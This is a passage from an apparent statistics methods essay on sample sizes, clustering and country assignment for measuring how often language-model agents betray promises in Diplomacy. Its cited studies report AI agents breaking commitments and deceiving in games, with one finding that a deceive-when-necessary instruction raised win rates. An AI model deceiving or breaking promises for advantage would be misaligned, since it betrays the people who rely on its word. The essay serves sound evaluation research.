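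These ratios also show how strongly related questions can correlate. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* calculates ρ from a known design effect as (design effect − 1)/(m − 1). For MGSM that gives (3.5 − 1)/9, or about 0.28 (own calculation). This figure may not apply to Diplomacy, because MGSM's related questions are translations of one another, but it shows that 0.1 is not necessarily a cautious assumption.

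**Resampling whole games.** A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. A program draws ten games at random from the pilot's ten, allowing repeats, and computes the betrayal rate across all the promises in the games drawn. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Drawing promises individually would treat them as independent and reproduce the naive interval. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) resamples whole pairs of agents for this reason, describing rounds within one agent's game as "strongly autocorrelated".

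The game bootstrap, which resamples whole games, works with unequal numbers of promises per game and with complicated statistics. With few games, its intervals are too narrow because it draws only on the observed games and lacks a small-sample correction like the one the t distribution provides.

| Method applied to the ten-game pilot | 95% margin around 40% |
|---|---|
| All 500 promises treated as independent | ±4.3 points |
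| Cluster-robust, no small-sample correction | ±10.1 points |
| Bootstrap over games | about ±10 points |
| Game means with the t distribution | ±12.3 points |

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a free Python library that makes this bootstrap easy to run. The library takes a table with one row per test item, and its function cluster_ci resamples whole clusters to produce an interval. The paper presents this function as a direct answer to the problem that Miller measured. For Diplomacy, each row would be a promise and each cluster a game. The library's function for planning a study also takes a correlation called ρ, but there ρ is the fraction of items on which shared difficulty links two models' results. Entering an intraclass correlation would give a wrong sample size, so users should first calculate the number of independent promises needed, then multiply it by the design effect themselves.

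**A mixed model.** The last method models the differences between games explicitly. For yes-or-no outcomes it usually takes this form:

log-odds of breaking a promise = average + effect of the model + effect of the game

A mixed model assumes that the game effects follow a normal distribution and estimates its variance. It can include the country, the year and the type of promise, and it gives longer games more weight without letting them dominate. It works less well with small samples. With ten games, the estimated variance may be zero, in which case the model treats the promises as independent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* tried mixed models, found that they converged unreliably, and used cluster-robust standard errors instead.

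Researchers often estimate ρ from a mixed model, as *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* did for medical trials. For yes-or-no outcomes, software may report ρ on the log-odds scale, but the design effect needs ρ on the scale of the outcomes themselves, which the pilot calculation gives.

For a study with ten or twenty games per model, few methods work better than a t-test on game means. None of these methods can make up for having only three or four games. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests that when samples are small or outcomes are rare, planners simulate the study to find its statistical power, or add clusters to allow for the t distribution.

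### When games differ in their number of promises

Real games won't all contain the same number of promises. A model that loses its last unit in 1904 stops making them, and a betrayed neighbor may stop negotiating. "The betrayal rate" could then mean either the fraction of promises broken across all games or the average of each game's fraction.

Suppose a model breaks 45 of 90 promises in one game and 1 of 10 in another. The ratio of totals is 46/100, or 46%. The mean of the game rates is (50% + 10%)/2, or 30%. The ratio of totals estimates the chance that a randomly chosen promise is broken, so it suits claims about how far to trust a single promise. The mean of the game rates estimates the average rate in a randomly chosen game, so it suits claims about how the model behaves in a typical game. If long games really do involve more betrayal, adding more games would not make the two figures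 converge. Researchers should choose one measure before they see the results. They also need a rule for games without promises, which have no rate.

Plain cluster-robust standard errors and the usual bootstrap over games apply to the ratio of totals, while an analysis of game means estimates the mean of rates. The mean of rates gives a game with ten promises as much influence as one with ninety, although the smaller game's rate is much noisier. Rutterford and colleagues recommend weighting for efficiency, but weighting each game by its number of promises turns the mean of rates into the ratio of totals.

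Precision also falls when some games contain more promises than others. Rutterford and colleagues give an adjusted design effect, 1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ, where m̄ is the average number of promises per game and CV is their standard deviation divided by that average. They recommend allowing for the variation once CV exceeds 0.23. If the games average 50 promises with a standard deviation of 25, the design effect rises from 5.9 to 7.15, and 1,000 promises in 20 games provide as much information as about 140 independent ones instead of 170 (own calculation).

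### When the games themselves are linked

All these calculations assume that one game doesn't influence the next, which is true if every game starts with a blank memory. The assumption fails in Chan's experiment because every agent wrote down lessons after each game, and its prompts in later games included up to eight of them. Chan calls such a series of linked games a campaign and ran each of six experimental conditions as a single campaign of 10 or 11 games.

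The games in a campaign changed as memories built up. One state's invasion of a rival's home territory became more common later in the campaign, and across four campaigns under the same condition, the share of games with that invasion ranged from 40% to 100%. The campaign is therefore the independent unit. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), which uses a different game, correctly resamples single games when the agents have no memory and whole runs when they do. But some of its comparisons rest on only 5 to 10 runs, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

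Chan's main test compares who won in 41 games under four conditions and gives a p-value of about 0.001, but it shuffles the games as if they were independent. Each condition had only one campaign, so it provides only one independent observation. Chan acknowledges that the result can't separate the effect of a condition from ordinary differences between campaigns.

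## Unequal countries and how to assign models to them

Even when games are independent, a comparison of two models can be misleading if the models played different countries. Some countries win more often than others. The country also affects how many promises a player makes, to whom, and how many the player has reason to break.

### How the countries differ

England starts with two fleets and an army, Russia with two of each, and the other five countries with two armies and a fleet. England and Turkey sit in corners of the board, while Austria, Germany and Italy are in the middle. Austria, Germany and Russia each share a land border with the home territory of three other countries, France and Italy with two, Turkey with one and England with none (own count from the standard map). These counts understate the contact between countries, because fleets can attack across the sea and rivals often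 meet first in unowned provinces, as Austria and Turkey do in the Balkans.

Large collections of human games show how much these differences affect results. Burton, in *The Statistician*, a column in an online Diplomacy magazine, counted the results of 4,516 full-press games played by email under the standard rules. Nearly all ended with one country reaching 18 centers or in an equally shared draw. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected 156,468 human games to train an agent. About two-thirds were full-press and a fifth were no-press, and their table of results does not separate the two.

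| Country | Win (Burton, full-press) | Win or draw (Burton, full-press) | Win (Paquette, mixed) | Draw (Paquette, mixed) | Defeated (Paquette, mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5.9% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| England | 6.5% | 35.1% | 4.6% | 43.7% | 29.1% |
| France | 7.5% | 39.3% | 6.1% | 43.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany | 6.4% | 30.4% | 5.3% | 35.9% | 40.4% |
| Italy | 4.6% | 28.4% | 3.6% | 36.5% | 40.2% |
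| Russia | 8.2% | 31.8% | 6.6% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Turkey | 6.3% | 34.3% | 7.2% | 43.1% | 26.0% |

The archive's rows add up to less than 100%, presumably because they omit players who survived a game that someone else won. If so, Austria survived to the end in about 52% of games and France in about 74%. The last digits are unreliable, since the seven win rates sum to 37.7% but the same table gives 39.9% as the share of games with a winner.

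The main differences between countries are too large to be chance. In Burton's full-press games, Russia's win rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than Italy's, with a standard error of about 0.5 points (own calculation). The World Diplomacy Database, which covers 11,381 face-to-face tournament and league games, has elimination rates for 45 separate years, and Austria's was higher than France's in every one.

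Which country does best depends on the outcome measured, who is playing, and whether they can communicate. Russia won most often in Burton's full-press games, but France won or drew most often. Turkey had the highest win rate in Paquette and colleagues' archive but only the fifth highest in Burton's full-press games. In 4,262 no-press games, Burton found that France won 13.2% and Russia only 7.0%. The seven countries' win rates also varied more in no-press games, where their standard deviation was 32% of their mean, than in full-press games, where it was 17%. Burton attributes Russia's low no-press win rate to its need to negotiate even for its first extra unit, since it's the only country that can't guarantee itself an unowned center in 1901.

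### Whether language models show the same pattern

A search found no country-by-country results for language models. The largest published benchmark always had the tested model play France, so it can't be used to compare countries.

Figures from human games are a poor substitute. If the ranking of countries changes between two groups of humans, it could easily change again when all seven players are language models. For example, Duffy and colleagues found that Mistral-Small, one of the smaller models they tested, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time before they rewrote its instructions. Such passive neighbors might make Austria much safer than the human record suggests.

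Results for an older kind of AI hint at this. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) introduces SearchBot, which searches over possible moves to choose its orders and sends no messages. It played 116 games against people on a Diplomacy website, under a scoring system in which the average player gets 14.3%. As England it scored 38.0%, where humans average 12.6%. As Turkey, a strong country for humans on that site, it scored only 14.6%. The 23-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points and compares its best and worst countries out of seven, so chance could explain it. Still, dividing a language model's win rate by the human average for the country it played is not a sound correction.

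### Why the country affects betrayal and alliance rates

A country with more neighbors has more players to make promises to, so the model playing it will tend to break more promises. The betrayal rate rises only if the extra promises are of a kind that the model breaks more often, and they probably are. Duffy and colleagues found higher betrayal rates against immediate neighbors. They also found that models broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support but only 10% to 30% of their promises of neutrality, so a country that mostly exchanges promises of neutrality will tend to look honest.

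Suppose a model breaks 60% of its promises to neighbors and 20% of its promises to everyone else. As Austria it makes 75% of its promises to neighbors, so its betrayal rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. As Turkey it makes only 25% of its promises to neighbors, so its betrayal rate is 30%, even though it treats neighbors the same way in both countries. These percentages are invented, but some shift like this seems hard to avoid.

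The effect on yes-or-no outcomes can be even larger. If a model has an independent 15% chance of attacking each allied neighbor during a game, it betrays at least one ally in 15% of games when it has one such neighbor and in 1 − 0.85³ = 39% of games when it has three.

Geography also affects how much a betrayal gains. The board has a natural defensive line with 17 supply centers on each side, and a winner needs 18. A later article by Burton in *The Statistician*, based on 10,953 games with and without messages, shows that winners usually own most of the centers on their own side of the line and very few on the other. England won 7.0% of all games, but only 3.0% of those in which Germany survived. Turkey won 8.3% of all games, but only 1.9% of those in which Austria survived. These drops are partly arithmetic, since a country with 18 centers leaves few for anyone else. But England won 10.1%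 of the games in which Turkey survived, more than its usual share, so the effect also depends on which country survives. A model that plays England to win therefore has more reason to betray Germany than Turkey, whatever its general tendency to keep promises.

Alliances also depend on geography. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* counts the draws shared by each group of countries. England, France and Turkey shared 22 and England and France alone shared 17, while neither Austria nor Italy appears in any of the seven most common groups. Sharing a draw isn't the same as meeting a definition of alliance, but the pattern suggests that two models that often happened to play England and France could look like natural partners because of the countries they were assigned.

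### How uneven assignment creates a false difference

Suppose two identical models, A and B, each break 50% of their promises as Austria and 30% as Turkey. Each plays ten games and makes the same number of promises in every game.

| | Games as Austria | Games as Turkey | Betrayal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 2 | 46% |
| Model B | 2 | 8 | 34% |

Model A's betrayal rate appears 12 points higher, entirely because of how countries were assigned. A larger study with the same imbalance would be more misleading, because the false difference would stay at 12 points while the standard error shrank. If game rates within a country vary with a standard deviation of 17 points, about the spread in the previous section's ten-game pilot, the false gap at 100 games per model would be about 4.5 standard errors (own calculation). It would be significant under every test in that section. Those methods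 measure chance variation between games and can't detect that one model mostly played Austria.

### Weighting the countries equally

If each model has played every country, a researcher can remove this bias afterwards with a stratified estimator. It calculates the model's rate separately for each country and then takes the plain average of the seven:

stratified rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇) / 7

Here r₁ is the average of the model's game rates as Austria, r₂ is the average as England, and so on. The result estimates how the model would behave if it were equally likely to play each country. In the two-country example, this method gives (50% + 30%) / 2 = 40% for both models.

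Its standard error combines the uncertainty from each country:

SE = (1/7) × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + … + s₇²/n₇)

where n₁ is the number of games as Austria and s₁ is the standard deviation of the results in those games. A country with a single game has no standard deviation of its own, so small studies have to assume that the spread is the same in every country and estimate it from all of them together.

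In SearchBot's games against humans, the website assigned its country at random, and it played each country between 14 times (Italy) and 19 times (France). Its raw average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Weighting the countries equally gave 26.9%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The weighting made little difference because the games were already spread almost evenly across countries.

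Stratifying by country matters more when a model's games are unevenly divided among countries, but it then also reduces precision. Suppose a model plays 14 games, eight as France and one as each other country. If results vary by the same amount for every country, the stratified rate is only as precise as one from eight evenly divided games (own calculation), because six games carry six-sevenths of the weight. If the model never played Italy, the stratified rate can't be calculated. Planning the assignment in advance avoids both problems.

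### Fixed, random and rotated countries

The simplest plan is to have every model play the same country. Differences between countries then can't bias the comparison or add noise to it, and all the games go toward measuring one number well. However, the resulting claim covers only that country. Model A may break more promises than model B as France but fewer as Turkey.

An experiment by SearchBot's developers also shows how much the choice of country could matter. Two of the world's best human players took turns playing against six copies of SearchBot, five times as each country. They averaged 5.7%, well below the 14.3% that an even match would give. They scored 40% as France and 0% as every other country. A study that used only one country for the humans would have concluded that experts beat the bot easily if that country was France, and that they never do if it was any other.

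This isn't strong evidence that France is special against SearchBot. A score of 40% in five games presumably means two wins, and two wins scattered at random over the 35 games would fall in the same country 12% of the time (own calculation). Whether or not France is special, the single-country result would have been a poor estimate of the average.

**Random assignment.** Drawing countries by lot before each game, as in the official rules, is unbiased because no model gets better countries on average across all possible draws. Paquette and colleagues used random draws for a tournament of 1,378 games and acknowledged that their ratings ignored the inequality of the countries. With that many games, the omission probably did little harm.

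A small study has only one random assignment of countries, though, and it may be uneven. A model that plays 14 games, each as a random country, has a 63% chance of missing at least one country (own calculation).

How much noise random assignment adds depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose a model's betrayal rate ranges from 30% in its most honest country to 50% in its least honest, with a standard deviation of about 7 points between countries and, as before, 17 points between games within a country. Random assignment then needs about 17% more games than an even split to reach the same precision (own calculation). For wins, it adds very little noise. In Burton's full-press games, differences between countries account for only about 0.2% of the variance in whether a given player wins, because almost all of the variance comes from the uncertainty of a game that each player usually does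 not win. The reason to balance countries in a study of win rates is therefore to avoid an unlucky assignment, since balancing barely improves average precision.

With seven models, a rotation gives each model each country exactly once in seven games. In the first game, models 0 to 6 play Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, in that order. In each later game, every model moves to the next country in the list, and the model that played Turkey moves to Austria.

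Each model's plain average is now also its stratified average, but the models keep the same order relative to each other. Model 1 is always one place after model 0, so they play England and France together, then France and Germany, but never Austria and Russia. Model 0 also never plays France against model 1's England. Over the seven games, models 0 and 2 share a land border three times, while model 1 shares one with each of them only twice. Repeating the rotation wouldn't change these proportions. If model 2 is unusually treacherous, model 0 will probably suffer from it more than model 1 will, simply because of their order in the list.

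### The 42-game schedule

A longer schedule removes this problem. It uses arithmetic modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7, so that 9 becomes 2 and 14 becomes 0. In each game, model x plays the country with the number

ax + b (modulo 7)

where a is a number from 1 to 6 and b is a number from 0 to 6. The 6 × 7 combinations of a and b give 42 games. The simple rotation is the part of the schedule with a = 1. The other values of a rearrange the models so that different ones become neighbors.

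These are the six games with b = 0:

| a | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
| 2 | Austria | France | Italy | Turkey | England | Germany | Russia |
| 3 | Austria | Germany | Turkey | France | Russia | England | Italy |
| 4 | Austria | Italy | England | Russia | France | Turkey | Germany |
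| 5 | Austria | Russia | Germany | England | Turkey | Italy | France |
| 6 | Austria | Turkey | Russia | Italy | Germany | France | England |

The other 36 games come from moving every model in each row down the list of countries by one place, then two, and so on up to six.

No two models are assigned the same country in the same game. If models x and y were, a(x − y) would be a multiple of 7. Since 7 is prime, either a or x − y would then be a multiple of 7, but neither can be.

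The schedule's main property is that any two models occupy any two countries, in a given order, in exactly one game. To see why, pick models x and y and ask for the games in which x plays country c and y plays country d. Both of these must hold modulo 7:

ax + b = c
ay + b = d

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a(x − y) = c − d. Because 7 is prime, each nonzero number modulo 7 can be multiplied by exactly one number to give 1, so we can divide by x − y. This gives one value of a, which isn't zero because c and d are different countries. The first equation then gives one value of b.

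For example, in the game where model 1 plays France (2) and model 4 plays Italy (4), a + b = 2 and 4a + b = 4. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3a = 2, so a = 3, because 3 × 3 = 9, which leaves 2 when divided by 7. Then b = 2 − 3 = −1, which is the same as 6 modulo 7. As a check, model 4 plays 3 × 4 + 6 = 18, which leaves 4, the number for Italy.

At least 42 games are needed to achieve this. Two particular models can occupy 7 × 6 = 42 different ordered pairs of countries, and each game puts them in only one, so covering all 42 takes at least 42 games. The schedule covers them for all 21 pairs of models in the same 42 games.

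Over the schedule, each model plays each country six times, and every pair of models shares a land border in 14 of the 42 games. Researchers can then compare which models ally with or attack each other without the map favoring some pairs.

Half the schedule is enough if it doesn't matter which model in a pair plays which country. The 21 games with a equal to 1, 2 or 4 assign each pair of models to each pair of countries once, so model 0 might play France against model 1's Germany without the two ever swapping. Each model still plays every country three times, and every pair shares a border in a third of its games. This seems a good compromise for a study of individual models' betrayal rates.

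Neither version balances groups of three models. There are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways to assign countries to three models, so covering them all takes at least 210 games. This could matter for a claim that two models tend to ally against a third.

Researchers should number the models by lot. They should also run the games in a random order, because a model served over the internet may change during the study. SearchBot's developers kept fixing bugs and updating their agent over the three months of its games against humans. If an agent played all its games as Austria first and all its games as Turkey last, an update in between would look like an effect of the country. If a game crashes, the replacement needs the same assignment of models to countries. Dropping the game or drawing a new assignment leaves each of the seven models one game short in the country it was playing.

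## Opponents, copies of a model and claims about model families

The 42-game schedule gives every model each country equally often, but the seven results in a game are still not independent, because each player's result depends on what the other six do. A game between seven models can therefore yield much less information than seven independent trials. Seating several copies of one model in the same game to collect data faster can also yield much less information than the number of seats suggests.

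### Seats that share a game

In Diplomacy, one player's gain is mostly another's loss. Once players own all 34 supply centers, every center that France gains is one that somebody else loses, and if one player wins, the other six don't. Suppose seven evenly matched players divide a fixed total. Call the variance of each player's score σ² and the covariance between any two scores c. The total never changes, so its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of seven variances and 7 × 6 = 42 covariances:

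7σ² + 42c = 0

So c = −σ²/6, and any two players' scores have a correlation of −1/6.

The effect is clearest when all seven seats are copies of one model. In every game that has a winner, exactly one of the seven copies wins, however good the model is, so these games give no information about its strength. If k copies of a slightly stronger model play against 7 − k equal opponents, the game shows whether one of the copies won. A yes-or-no result with probability p gives information about strength in proportion to p(1 − p), and here p is about k/7. Such a game therefore gives as much information as k(7 − k)/6 games with a single copy. This equals 1.7 single-copy games for two copies, 2 for three or four copies, and only 1 for six copies (own calculation). Adding a second or third copy gives more information per game, but three copies in one game give less than one copy in each of three games.

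Betrayals in the same game are probably positively correlated, because a player who breaks a promise gives the victim a reason to retaliate, which raises both players' betrayal rates. If the correlation between seats were 0.2, which is only a guess, seven copies of a model in one game would have a design effect of 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2. They would provide about as much information on the model's betrayal rate as 3.2 independent seats.

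The sign of the correlation also matters when two models play in the same game. The variance of the difference between their scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between seats. For wins, with ρ = −1/6, the standard error is 8% larger than if the seats were independent. For betrayal rates, with ρ = 0.2, it is 11% smaller. When two models answer the same test questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each question, and a Diplomacy researcher can do the same with the difference in each game. This accounts for a correlation of either sign without a guess at its size, but it doesn't remove the models' influence on each other. If model A's lies provoke model B to lie as well, the gap between them will be smaller in shared games than in separate ones.

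### A rate belongs to a model and its opponents

The best evidence of how much opponents matter comes from *When Agents Lie*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The study tested GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) and Llama-4-Maverick (Meta) in six games, each played by groups of five agents. Agents announced their actions one after another, and after each round they rated how much they trusted the others. Those ratings were added to their next planning prompts. There were 126 conditions, 18 with five copies of one model and 108 with a mixed group. Each condition had 20 runs of ten rounds, which gave about 126,000 observations of one agent in one round.

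With five copies at the table, Claude's rate of broken commitments ranged from 0% to 62% across the six games, GPT's from 15% to 97% and Llama's from 10% to 99%. The paper describes every model as breaking anywhere from almost none to almost all of its commitments, which fits Llama better than Claude.

The mixed groups are more relevant to Diplomacy because the rules stay the same and only the opponents change. In the game Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5. The lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, with a deduction for each player's own effort.

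| Group in Weakest Link | Claude's broken commitments | GPT's broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 0% | 15% |
| One Claude, announcing first, and four GPTs | 60% | 11% |
| One Claude, announcing last, and four GPTs | 13% | 12% |
| One GPT, announcing first, and four Claudes | 4% | 21% |
| One GPT, announcing last, and four Claudes | 2% | 2% |

Claude looks perfectly honest when it plays with copies of itself, but far less honest than GPT when it announces first to four GPTs. One plausible reason is that effort above the group's minimum is wasted, so a player who promises an effort of 5 and then expects others to do less has a reason to cut back.

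Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 60% and 13%. Even if each of the 20 runs were entirely honest or entirely dishonest, which is the worst case for precision, the 47-point gap would be about 3.5 standard errors (own calculation). But this is the largest effect of announcing position on a lone agent among the study's 36 combinations of game and pairing, so it overstates the typical effect. An average over all six games is a fairer summary. When the lone agent announced first, replacing a Claude agent's four copies with four GPTs moved its rate up or down by 25 points on average, and replacing a GPT agent's four copies with four Claudes moved its rate by 30 points (own calculation). Some of that movement is chance, but probably not most of it.

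Opponents also affected success. In the diner's dilemma, Llama earned about 3.00 per round when it played with copies of itself. But when it announced first as the only Llama among four GPTs, it earned 0.82 while they earned 2.37, and among four Claudes it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. According to the paper, Llama tended to treat announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. A ranking of these models would therefore depend on how many players in the pool trusted announcements.

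The measured rate of broken commitments can also depend on the length of the game. Five Claudes playing the diner's dilemma broke every commitment in the first round, 6% in the second, and 27% on average over ten rounds. One-round games would have given a rate of 100%. A turn limit in Diplomacy could have a similar effect.

These are small games with fixed payoffs, and the size of the effects may not carry over to a seven-player board game. *When Agents Lie* warns against citing its rates as estimates for deployed systems outside the conditions tested. In Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues report that Kimi-K2 also changed its behavior against stronger opponents. A betrayal rate should therefore be reported with the opponents' names and versions, the share of seats each filled, and the length of the games.

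### What remains of a disposition

A model can have a disposition to betray even if its betrayal rate moves from 0% to 60% when its opponents change, because a disposition can depend on circumstances. Glass, for example, is fragile because it tends to break when struck, even though most glasses are intact. "Keeps promises to copies of itself but often breaks them with strangers" describes the same kind of conditional tendency, and it may be more useful than an average rate.

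Such a pattern is a disposition if it persists. Some patterns in *When Agents Lie* were very stable within a condition. For example, in a game about whether to visit a crowded bar, five Llamas broke between 95% and 100% of their commitments in each of the ten rounds. A harder test is to estimate a model's responses against some opponents and then predict its behavior against new ones. If the predictions hold, the responses describe the model and are more than a list of separate rates for each opponent. The study included three models, so each could meet only two others, which is too few for that test.

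Two careful studies can also rank the same models differently because a model's behavior can depend on its opponents. Suppose model A breaks 20% of its promises to honest opponents and 60% of its promises to treacherous ones, while model B breaks 35% of its promises to everyone. If a quarter of A's promises go to treacherous opponents, its overall rate is 30% and B looks worse. If half do, A's rate is 40% and A looks worse. More games would reduce the uncertainty in each ranking but wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because each ranking is correct for its own pool of opponents.

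In the 42-game schedule, each of the seven models faces the other six but never a copy of itself, so no two models face quite the same opponents. The most treacherous model plays against all the others but not against itself. If betrayal provokes betrayal, the other models' betrayal rates rise, which narrows the gap between them and the most treacherous model. A cleaner comparison of two models would seat each of them, in separate games, with the same six opponents.

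### Which errors more games can reduce

A model's instructions can matter as much as its opponents. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models play a four-player conquest game based on Risk, with private, unenforceable deals. They drew the players at random from six models and reused the same starting positions for each comparison. Instructions to bargain harder or to seek more support each raised an agent's win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and an instruction to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Over 162 starting positions, the largest gain was about 2.1 standard errors if we ignore the matching of positions (own calculation), so its exact size is uncertain. On a smaller set of positions, the strongest model won 44.6% of games and the average agent won 22.0%, so the instruction to deceive raised the win rate almost half as much as replacing an average model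 with the best one. Aggressive prompts also changed behavior in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games.

Even the goals given to the other agents can affect a model's honesty. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. Surprisingly, the agents deceived most often when their goals were aligned, in 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% when they competed and 19.31% when the group was mixed.

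All of this extends the earlier equation for a single game, written here for the betrayal rate:

rate = average + model + country + opponents + prompt + (model × opponents) + (model × prompt) + game

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. They describe how much more or less this model reacts to these opponents or this prompt than other models do. The effects are crossed when every model meets every group of opponents and every prompt. The "game" term is the effect of chance on a single game.

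When two models meet the same opponents under the same prompts, and play each country equally often, the plain effects of country, opponents and prompt cancel out of the comparison. What remains is:

variance of the gap = 2 × (V₁/O + V₂/P + V₃/G)

Here V₁ is the variance of the model × opponents interaction, V₂ that of model × prompt, and V₃ the variance between games. O is the number of different opponent groups, P the number of prompts, and G the number of games per model. More games shrink only the last term, so a study with one opponent group and one prompt does not reduce V₁ or V₂ at all. Countries add no such term, even if models react to them differently, because there are only seven and a study can include them all.

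Suppose game rates have a standard deviation of 17 points, as in the ten-game pilot. Suppose also that the opponent and prompt interactions have standard deviations of 8 and 5 points, both invented figures.

| Games per model | Opponent groups | Prompts | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 14.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 13.4 points |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 9.6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 7.2 points |
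| 200 | 10 | 5 | 5.1 points |

Under these assumptions, 20 varied games are far better than 200 repetitive ones (own calculation). The table assumes a claim about opponents and prompts in general. If the claim covers only the one group and the one prompt used, the 200 repetitive games are excellent, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

Miller describes a simpler version of this limit for test questions. Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the randomness from its answers but not the randomness from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

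Ten opponent groups provide less information than the formula suggests if they all come from the same few models. O'Neill and colleagues' random draws average over many combinations of opponents, but all the opponents come from a pool of six models from three families. Their data don't show how the agents would fare against a model outside that pool.

### Claims about families

A claim such as "Claudes betray more", which the September 2026 chart supposedly showed, adds another level of sampling because it is about a family of models, and the individual models are the sample. Models from one developer can differ greatly, as the GPT models in *Four Bridges* did.

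Even if an unlimited number of games measured each model's betrayal rate perfectly, comparing four models from each of two families would be a t-test on eight numbers. If betrayal rates within each family have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the gap between the two family averages is s × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71s. With eight models and two averages, there are six degrees of freedom, so the threshold for significance is 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96. For 80% statistical power, the true gap must be about 0.91 standard errors above that threshold, which makes it (2.45 + 0.91) × 0.71s, or about 2.4s.

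If s is 10 points and each model plays an unlimited number of games, one family's rate of broken promises must be about 24 percentage points higher than the other's before the study is likely to detect the difference. With 20 games per model, the gap must be about 25 points (own calculation, with the same 17-point variation between games and no variation in opponents or prompts). Playing more than 20 games per model therefore lowers the detectable gap by less than 2 points. If s is 25 points, which seems possible given the spread in *Four Bridges*, the gap must be about 60 points.

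Adding models helps much more than adding games. With eight models per family, the detectable gap falls to about 1.5s, and detecting a gap of 1s takes 17 per family. Few developers have 17 models worth testing, and models released close together may share much of their training, so they may not count as separate observations. The models' ages and sizes also need to match across families. Otherwise, in a comparison of new Claudes with old GPTs, an effect of release date could look like a difference between developers.

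### When the listed models are enough

A reasonable objection to this is that someone who compares eight named models may have no interest in any others. Those eight are then the whole population, so the choice of models adds no sampling uncertainty.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, give this argument a formal basis. They argue that researchers should adjust for clustering if the population of interest contains clusters that are missing from the sample, or if the study assigned treatments to whole clusters instead of individuals. Correlation within clusters is not enough by itself to justify the adjustment.

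Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. They drew 10,000 random samples, each containing 1% of the people. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect in 95% of the samples. Clustered standard errors were about seven times larger, and their intervals contained the true effect in every sample, so they were needlessly wide. But if the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered errors would have been right and the ordinary ones wrong, even though the data would look the same. They conclude that both standard errors are correct, but for different questions, and that choosing between them requires knowing the study's design.

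With 20 games for each of the eight models, there are 80 games per family, and the standard error of the gap between these particular models is √(2 × 17²/80) = 2.7 points. The study could detect a gap of about 8 points between them with 80% statistical power, compared with 25 points for a claim about the families (own calculation).

A company choosing among eight models available today needs only the narrower claim that these four Claude models broke more promises than these four GPT models against these opponents. Clustering by model would hide a difference that matters to the company. The broader calculation is for anyone who wants to predict how the next Claude model will behave.

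It also applies to a claim that Anthropic's training causes more betrayal, even if the study includes every Claude ever released. Training acts on a whole model, so all of a model's games share the same treatment, which is the other reason for clustering. A model might betray often because of something peculiar to that release, and researchers can separate that from the effect of the developer's general methods only by comparing it with other models from the same developer.

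Restricting the claim to named models doesn't make the seats in a game independent, however. The formal result of Abadie and colleagues assumes that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's outcome, which is false for seven players who lie to and attack one another. Researchers therefore have to treat each game as a cluster, even when their claim covers only the named models.

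## How many games a betrayal, alliance or win rate needs

Once each game counts as a cluster, the sample-size formula and the design effect together give the number of games. The formula gives n, the number of independent observations that each model needs. Multiplying n by the design effect gives the number of clustered observations, and dividing by m, the number of observations per game, turns that into games:

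games per model = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

For betrayal rates of 40% and 50%, n is 385. With 50 promises per game and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so each model needs 385 × 5.9 / 50 = 45.4 games, which rounds up to 46. The figure of eight games in the opening section is for ρ = 0.

### Betrayal rates

Because the formula uses the normal distribution, it slightly underestimates the number of games needed for a t-test on a few dozen game means. Rutterford and colleagues cite a simple correction of one extra cluster per group for tests at the 5% level. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* recommends two extra clusters at the 5% level and four at the 1% level. The two sources agree at the 5% level if these numbers are totals for both groups.

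The table below includes this correction (own calculation). It assumes that:

- every game contains 50 promises, and ρ is the same for both models;
- the two models play in separate games, against the same opponents and equally often as each country;
- the researchers fix the number of games in advance and run one two-sided test at the 5% level, with 80% statistical power.

| Claim | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
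|---|---|---|---|
| 35% against 51% | 12 games per model | 19 | 47 |
| 40% against 50% | 28 | 47 | 122 |
| 40% against 45% | 107 | 182 | 482 |
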